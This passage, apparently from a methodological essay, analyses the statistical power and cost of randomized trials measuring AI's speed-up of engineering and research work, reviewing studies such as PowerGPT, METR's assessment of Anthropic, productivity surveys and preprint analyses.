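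Groups would also have to agree on what they are measuring. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* notes that RAND uses "uplift" for any increase in human performance from access to AI, while OpenAI has used it for improvements from one model version to the next.

### Using AI agents to test the protocol

Experts in a trial spend some of their time discovering that the instructions are unclear or the task is too easy. AI agents can find many of these faults before the experts start. Researchers can have an agent attempt the task a hundred times to see whether the scoring program breaks, whether a shortcut earns full marks, and whether the agent can finish the whole task alone in ten minutes.

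The agents can't replace the participants. Running one model a hundred times shows how much its results vary, but not how much people vary or when they trust a wrong answer. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes an earlier METR study that measured only AI working alone. METR could therefore draw only a hypothetical curve for people working with AI, on the assumption that they should do better than either people or AI alone if they use the AI wisely. The fixed-task pilot used people's actual work instead of that assumption.

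Agents can, however, serve as an extra arm if the trial measures what the human adds. AI runs cost little, so a trial can include enough of them to nearly eliminate chance error in that arm. With 12 people using AI and a large number of runs without a human, the standard error is about 0.20 instead of 0.29.

### Two methods in a trial of 24 people

Suppose researchers want to compare a new model with an old one and can recruit 24 engineers for a day each. They have eight different one-hour tasks. The table shows the smallest speed-up they would have an 80% chance of detecting for each way of using the day.

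| Each engineer's work | Smallest detectable speed-up |
|---|---|
| One task with one model | 2.31x |
| Eight tasks, all with one model | 1.65x |
| Four warm-up tasks with the old model, then four with the assigned model, adjusted for warm-up speed | 1.59x |
| Four tasks with each model | 1.29x |

The last three designs each use 192 hours of work. The warm-up helps a little, although only half of the tasks then count towards the outcome. The crossover helps far more because each engineer's general speed cancels out. A parallel-group trial with one task per person would need about 240 people to detect 1.29x.

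The researchers add a second method, a planned look at the data after the first 12 engineers. They stop there if the estimated speed-up is roughly 1.55x or more. If the new model truly doubles speed, they will stop about 95% of the time and avoid recruiting the other half of the engineers. If the true speed-up is 1.5x, they will stop a little under half of the time and use about 19 engineers on average. The smallest detectable speed-up for the full trial stays at about 1.29x.

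That figure applies only to the engineers in the trial. If the new model's advantage varies from person to person with a standard deviation of 0.3, the figure for engineers in general is about 1.36x. Eight tasks are also still a small sample of engineering work. Carry-over could bias the result too. If people who start with the new model learn something that makes them 1.1x faster when they return to the old one, a true speed-up of 1.5x will look like 1.43x. The researchers could avoid this by giving each engineer only one model, with the warm-up tasks first, but they could then reliably detect only speed-ups of about 1.6x or more.

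## Whether well-powered trials of expert research work are feasible

Engineers can finish eight one-hour tasks in a day, but a piece of research usually takes much longer. Suppose a trial pays experts $150 an hour for a 40-hour research task, or $6,000 per participant. With a standard deviation of 0.7, a parallel-group trial needs about 850 people per arm for 80% power to detect a 1.1x speed-up, 112 for 1.3x, 47 for 1.5x and 17 for 2x. The table shows total participant pay and how it changes with task length, hourly rate and a design that halves the sample.

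| Speed-up to detect | People in both arms | 40 hours at $150 | 8 hours at $150 | 160 hours at $150 | 40 hours at $500 | 40 hours at $150, half the sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1x | 1,700 | $10.2M | $2.0M | $41M | $34M | $5.1M |
| 1.3x | 224 | $1.3M | $270,000 | $5.4M | $4.5M | $670,000 |
| 1.5x | 94 | $560,000 | $110,000 | $2.3M | $1.9M | $280,000 |
| 2x | 34 | $200,000 | $41,000 | $820,000 | $680,000 | $100,000 |

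The size of the effect matters more than anything else in the table. Detecting a 1.1x effect requires a sample 18 times as large as detecting a 1.5x effect, and 50 times as large as detecting a 2x effect. If completion times vary more than assumed, with a standard deviation of 1.0, every figure in the table roughly doubles.

A crossover trial needs fewer people, but each person does more work, so the pay for detecting a 1.5x speed-up falls only from $560,000 to about $420,000. Splitting the work into shorter tasks saves far more. If every expert does some tasks with AI and some without, about 70 eight-hour tasks are enough to detect an average speed-up of 1.5x for those experts, and they cost about $83,000. However, few research questions divide into independent eight-hour pieces.

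The table also treats 40 hours as the average completion time. If 40 hours is instead the median, and the standard deviation of the natural log of completion time is 0.7, a few very slow participants raise the average to about 51 hours, and one person in forty needs more than 150. An 80-hour deadline would limit the cost, but about 16% of the people working without AI would miss it. METR's fixed-task pilot avoided this problem by measuring how much progress people had made when their time ran out.

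### The case that such trials are feasible

Larger claimed effects are cheaper to test. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) mentions informal reports from Anthropic staff that the company's internal models speed them up about 12-fold. Even if the true speedup were 4-fold, a trial with six people per arm would probably detect it and would cost $72,000 in pay.

Trials designed to detect smaller effects are still cheap compared with AI development. Training one leading model can cost more than $100 million, and the $1.3 million needed to detect a 1.3x speed-up would add about 1% to that. Fixed costs would raise the total, as they did in Active Site's $1.9 million trial. In the METR article on that trial, Righetti suggests that AI companies could pool contributions or that government AI safety institutes could run the trials.

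Righetti proposes running about two in-depth trials a year, and more over time. Companies would keep using benchmarks to test each model before release, and the trials would check whether the benchmarks were a good guide. This would suit trials of expert work, which take too long to fit between the end of training and a release. But Righetti says the plan works only if a company can tighten a model's safeguards after release. A warning six months after release would be too late for a model that anyone can download.

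#### A large effect in a small trial

Some professional tasks are short enough that a trial costs very little. Lu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Empowering Clinical Trial Design through AI*, tested PowerGPT, an AI system they had built to do power calculations for clinical trials. They randomly assigned 36 people at two American universities to use PowerGPT or conventional tools such as textbooks, statistical software and search engines. About half of the participants were statisticians, and the rest came from fields such as computer science and biomedicine. Everyone had three hours to choose a statistical test and calculate the required sample size for each of the same eight scenarios.

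The 17 people analyzed in the PowerGPT group took an average of 4.0 minutes per question (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 4.7). The 18 in the other group took 9.3 minutes (7.2 to 11.5), so PowerGPT made people about 2.3 times as fast. The PowerGPT group also got the sample size right more often, on about 93% of questions compared with 43% for the other group, if unfinished questions are counted as failures.

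The timed work in this trial totals about 26 hours, less than one participant would do in the 40-hour design. Assuming the usual illustrative spread and eight questions per person, a trial of this size can detect a speed-up of about 1.5x, so it had ample power to detect the speed-up it found.

The published intervals are too narrow, however, because Lu and colleagues analyzed the questions as if each came from a different person. They report a difference of 5.3 minutes, with an interval from 3.1 to 7.6. If times from the same person have a correlation of 0.26, as in the running example, the interval should run from about 1.4 to 9.2 minutes, and the result would still be significant. Leaving out unfinished questions probably understates how much PowerGPT helped, since the group without it left more questions unfinished.

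The tasks suited both the tool and the trial, because PowerGPT's designers had built in all eight of the tests and three experienced statisticians agreed on the correct answer to every question. The trial shows that a few dozen people are enough to detect a large effect of AI on short, well-defined work. It provides little evidence about how much AI would help the same people design a whole study.

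#### Recurring studies at $10,000 per model

The LessWrong essay that priced 50 one-hour tasks at around $10,000 proposed repeating such a study for every new model. That is $200 an hour, a plausible rate for software engineers. If the same engineers do 50 tasks with the new model and 50 with the old one, never repeating a task, the trial can detect a speed-up of about 1.4x or more. If a different group of ten engineers tests each model, differences between the groups raise the smallest detectable speed-up to about 1.8x.

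The essay also suggests having two or three engineers do each task, which would raise the cost to $20,000 or $30,000. With three engineers per task and the same people testing both models, the smallest detectable speed-up falls to about 1.2x. These costs assume that researchers can reuse the old model's results. But the essay recommends new tasks every few months, because old ones stop representing current work. Each time the tasks change, somebody has to write and test the new ones, and engineers have to do them with the old model too, which doubles the total pay.

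Measuring the gain over working without AI costs more. If AI makes the work 4x faster, tasks that take 50 hours with it take 200 hours without it, which adds $40,000. METR points out that this may make trials more expensive as AI improves. The essay suggests estimating the time without AI instead, but an error in those estimates would not shrink as the number of tasks grows. In METR's first trial, developers misjudged their own speed-up by a factor of about 1.5.

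$10,000 is a realistic price for a rough comparison of two models on short programming tasks. Even the essay's higher cost guess for specialists covers only an hour per task.

### Why research is harder to test

A programming task is finished when the code works, but good scientists can disagree about whether a research result is valuable, which adds noise to the scores. If half of the variation in scores comes from the judges, a trial needs twice as many participants as it would if the judges agreed. Researchers can reduce the noise by averaging several judges' scores, but qualified judges are expensive too.

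Long projects are harder to fund. Six months of full-time work is about 1,000 hours, or $150,000 per participant at the same rate. Participants' pay would then total $14 million in a trial able to detect a 1.5x speed-up and $5 million in one able to detect a 2x speed-up. Participants would also be using an outdated model by the end of the trial, unless the researchers let them switch to newer ones. The trial would then no longer measure the effect of any particular model.

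Important results are also rare. If 5% of projects produce one, a trial needs about 430 people per arm to detect a doubling of that rate. The trial would cost $5 million with 40-hour tasks and about $130 million with six-month projects.

A trial may run out of qualified people before it runs out of money. If a specialty has 500 people and one in ten agrees to take part, the trial has 25 people per arm and can detect a speed-up of about 1.8x. One in ten may be optimistic, since only about 2% of people responded when METR emailed them about a survey in early 2026, even though METR paid most respondents. A trial takes much more time than a survey and may require people to work without AI, which many METR developers had already refused to do, but it also pays more.

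#### When the best results matter most

Even with enough participants, a trial that compares average results may measure the wrong thing. If the value of research projects follows a bell curve on the log scale, with a standard deviation of 2, the best 5% of projects produce 64% of the total value. If AI then makes the other 95% of projects 50% more valuable but doesn't improve the top 5%, a typical project gains 50% while the total value rises by only 18%.

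A trial would fare worse in the opposite case, where AI doubles the value of the best 5% of projects and does nothing for the rest. Total value rises by 64%, but average log value rises by only 0.035, far too little for any realistic trial to detect. A trial of 94 projects would include about five of the best ones, or two or three per arm, which is too few to compare. Analyzing raw values instead of logarithms would measure the effect on total value, but a single exceptional project could then determine the result.

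Completion time has a related weakness, because AI can change which tasks people choose. METR gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard for their data. The dashboard would have taken far longer without AI, so a trial that timed it would show a large speed-up, even though the dashboard isn't important to the project.

These objections apply mainly to trials of whole projects. Researchers spend much of their week on tasks with a clear end, such as getting an experiment to run, cleaning data or checking a published result. Trials of these tasks are feasible, but it is still unclear how much speeding them up would speed up discoveries.

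### Trials of real research tasks

Checking published results is one of the easier research tasks to test, because the paper provides the answer. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reports a randomized study in which five evaluators reproduced results from 20 papers in machine learning and the social sciences, with and without an AI agent (OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.4). The evaluators did not know that two of the social science papers had previously failed to reproduce perfectly.

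Even if evaluators reproduced every paper once in each condition, 40 reproductions would give 80% power only for speed-ups of about 1.7x or more. Comparing times within each paper could make smaller speed-ups detectable. But five evaluators are a small sample of researchers, and if AI's effect varies between researchers with a standard deviation of 0.3, the smallest speed-up detectable with 80% power for researchers in general rises to about 1.9x. The evaluators were also authors of the study, so they knew what it was testing and may have hoped for a particular result.

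Larger studies exist. *LLM-Assisted Replication for Quantitative Social Science* (2026) describes a large replication exercise from 2025 that compared teams working without AI, teams assisted by AI and teams led by it. According to the paper, the field suits such comparisons because most studies follow standard patterns and use publicly available data. *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale* (2026) is a global randomized field experiment. Field experiments can be large because they usually add AI to work that people are already doing, so the study's budget doesn't have to cover the work itself.

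Studies of more open-ended projects have been much smaller, and two recent ones cannot estimate the effect of AI. In *We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* (2026), twelve researchers at one organization worked on research tasks for 100 minutes. Nobody worked without AI, so the authors cannot separate its effects from those of time pressure or unclear roles, and they say their study does not estimate an effect size. They want later studies to compare people working with shared AI tools, individual AI tools and no AI tools. Detecting a 1.5x difference between any two of these conditions would take 47 people per condition, or 141 in total.

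*Dr. Claw* (2026) tested an AI workspace for research with seven participants who had doctoral-level experience in AI. The participants had three weeks to get used to it, and the researchers logged their work with it as it happened. For work without AI, participants reported from memory how long recent tasks had taken, so faulty memory could distort the time comparison. Raters who did not know the condition scored the output of every stage, from ideas to finished paper, which protects the quality scores from the raters' expectations. Even if the researchers had randomized the conditions and timed both, a trial with seven people doing one task each way could reliably detect only a speed-up of about 2.9x or more.

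### Assessments, surveys and records as substitutes

Without large trials, estimates of how much AI speeds up research work rely on other evidence. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewing its researchers. METR also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, including 87 software engineers and 71 researchers.

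| Evidence | Estimate | Range | Meaning of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's judgment of Anthropic's rate of progress | about 2x | 1.3x to 3x | Values that would not surprise METR |
| Growth in Anthropic's benchmark index | 1.9x | 1.5x to 2.8x | 95% confidence interval |
| METR's survey, value of work | 1.4x to 2x | 1.4x to 2x | Medians for three wordings of the question |
| METR's survey, speed of work | 3x | none | Median for one question |
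| Hypothetical trial, 47 people per arm | 1.5x | 1.1x to 2.0x | 95% confidence interval |

#### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The figures for Anthropic compare its progress on well-specified tasks with its own progress from March 2024 to October 2025. The benchmark interval covers only one way of analyzing the scores. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), other analysis choices gave estimates from 1.1x to 2.9x, and including other companies' models gave 1.4x.

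If METR's range of 1.3x to 3x were a 95% confidence interval, it would be as wide as the interval from a trial with about 22 people per arm, which would cost roughly $260,000 in pay. The assessment took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks, or about 1,100 hours, which would cost $165,000 at $150 an hour. The two methods therefore have similar costs and precision, though they measure different things.

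A trial would measure how much faster researchers work. To get from METR's figure to that one, Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, reasons as follows:

- A model's capabilities depend on computing power for training as well as on better algorithms. If only algorithmic progress has sped up, it must have sped up by more than the overall rate, perhaps 2.5x to 3x. Cotra widens this to between 2x and 3x to allow for uncertainty.
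- Better algorithms require both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress grows with the square root of the work, so researchers' output must have risen by the square of 2x to 3x, or 4x to 9x.
- Each further advance is harder to find, so keeping up the faster pace takes still more work, perhaps 10x.

Each step adds uncertainty. Squaring a ratio doubles its uncertainty on the log scale, and the result is sensitive to the exponent that represents how much researchers' work matters. Raising that exponent from 0.5 to 0.55 changes the range from 4x to 9x to a range of 3.5x to 7.4x. Cotra calls the 10x figure very uncertain.

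The cause of the acceleration is also disputed. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive will also buy more computing power for their experiments, and that accounting for this reduces AI's share to less than half. With an exponent of 0.55 for work and 0.45 for computing power, doubling both doubles the rate of progress, while doubling work alone multiplies it by only 1.46. A randomized trial would remove this ambiguity by giving both arms the same computing power, but it could not show how much faster the whole company advances.

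Readers cannot check much of METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. A trial on a task that doesn't involve company secrets could publish its data.

Precision matters because Anthropic's safety policy refers to a doubling of its rate of progress. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in August the company publicly described the acceleration as "not yet by a factor of 2", while METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private version of the same document. No affordable trial could distinguish 1.97x from 2x. Even distinguishing a 1.8x speed-up from a 2x one would take about 690 people per arm and more than $8 million.

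A trial costs less when the estimates it has to distinguish are further apart. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x this year. If the dispute were about researchers' speed on a set task, a trial would need about 42 people per arm and $500,000 to distinguish 1.3x from 2x.

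#### Counts of code

Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) applies standard economic models to this figure and concludes that AI coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' effective output. The conclusion assumes that each line of code is as useful and concise as before, an assumption that Becker and colleagues distrusted. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with the modeling and the conclusion.

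#### Surveys

The wording of the questions in METR's survey matters much more than the sample size. If people's answers had a standard deviation of 0.7 on the log scale, the 95% interval for a median from 349 people would extend only about 10% in either direction. But the medians for the three questions about value range from 1.4x to 2x, although METR intended two of them to be nearly equivalent.

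People may also misjudge their own gains. If they still overestimated their speed by the factor of 1.5 found in METR's first trial, the reported 3x would be 2x. Nobody has measured whether the error is still that large with newer tools. METR staff, who know about the earlier finding, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR also examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures. It could see public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

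The low response rate adds another bias, because people who are enthusiastic about AI may be more willing to respond. A trial can also have selection bias from volunteering, but it measures work without AI among its participants instead of relying on their guesses.

Some company surveys have been too small as well. METR notes that the surveys published with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 had fewer than 20 respondents. In a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) concluded that the report's survey results provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of the sample size and how the company had framed the questions.

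Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* shows that the interpretation of self-reported productivity gains depends heavily on what people mean by them. It defines a fourfold speed-up as one where the company would be equally happy to lose all AI assistance if its technical staff could instead do four hours of work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. According to the article, the Mythos model is very unlikely to have achieved this, even though staff had reported a fourfold gain in productivity.

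#### Publication records

Records of published papers offer the largest samples. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) describes how Kusumegi and colleagues analyzed 2.1 million preprints and inferred from the text which authors had started using AI. Those authors then produced 36% to 60% more papers, depending on the preprint server.

With so many papers, chance error is tiny. But Renault and colleagues object that the analysis counts people as AI users from the first paper a detector flags, and authors who already publish more have more chances to be flagged. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 5% of papers written without AI. An author with two papers has about a 10% chance of being counted as a user, and an author with ten has a 40% chance. AI use would then appear to go with higher output even if nobody had used AI. A trial that randomly assigned access to a few hundred authors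 could break that link without paying for any of their research.
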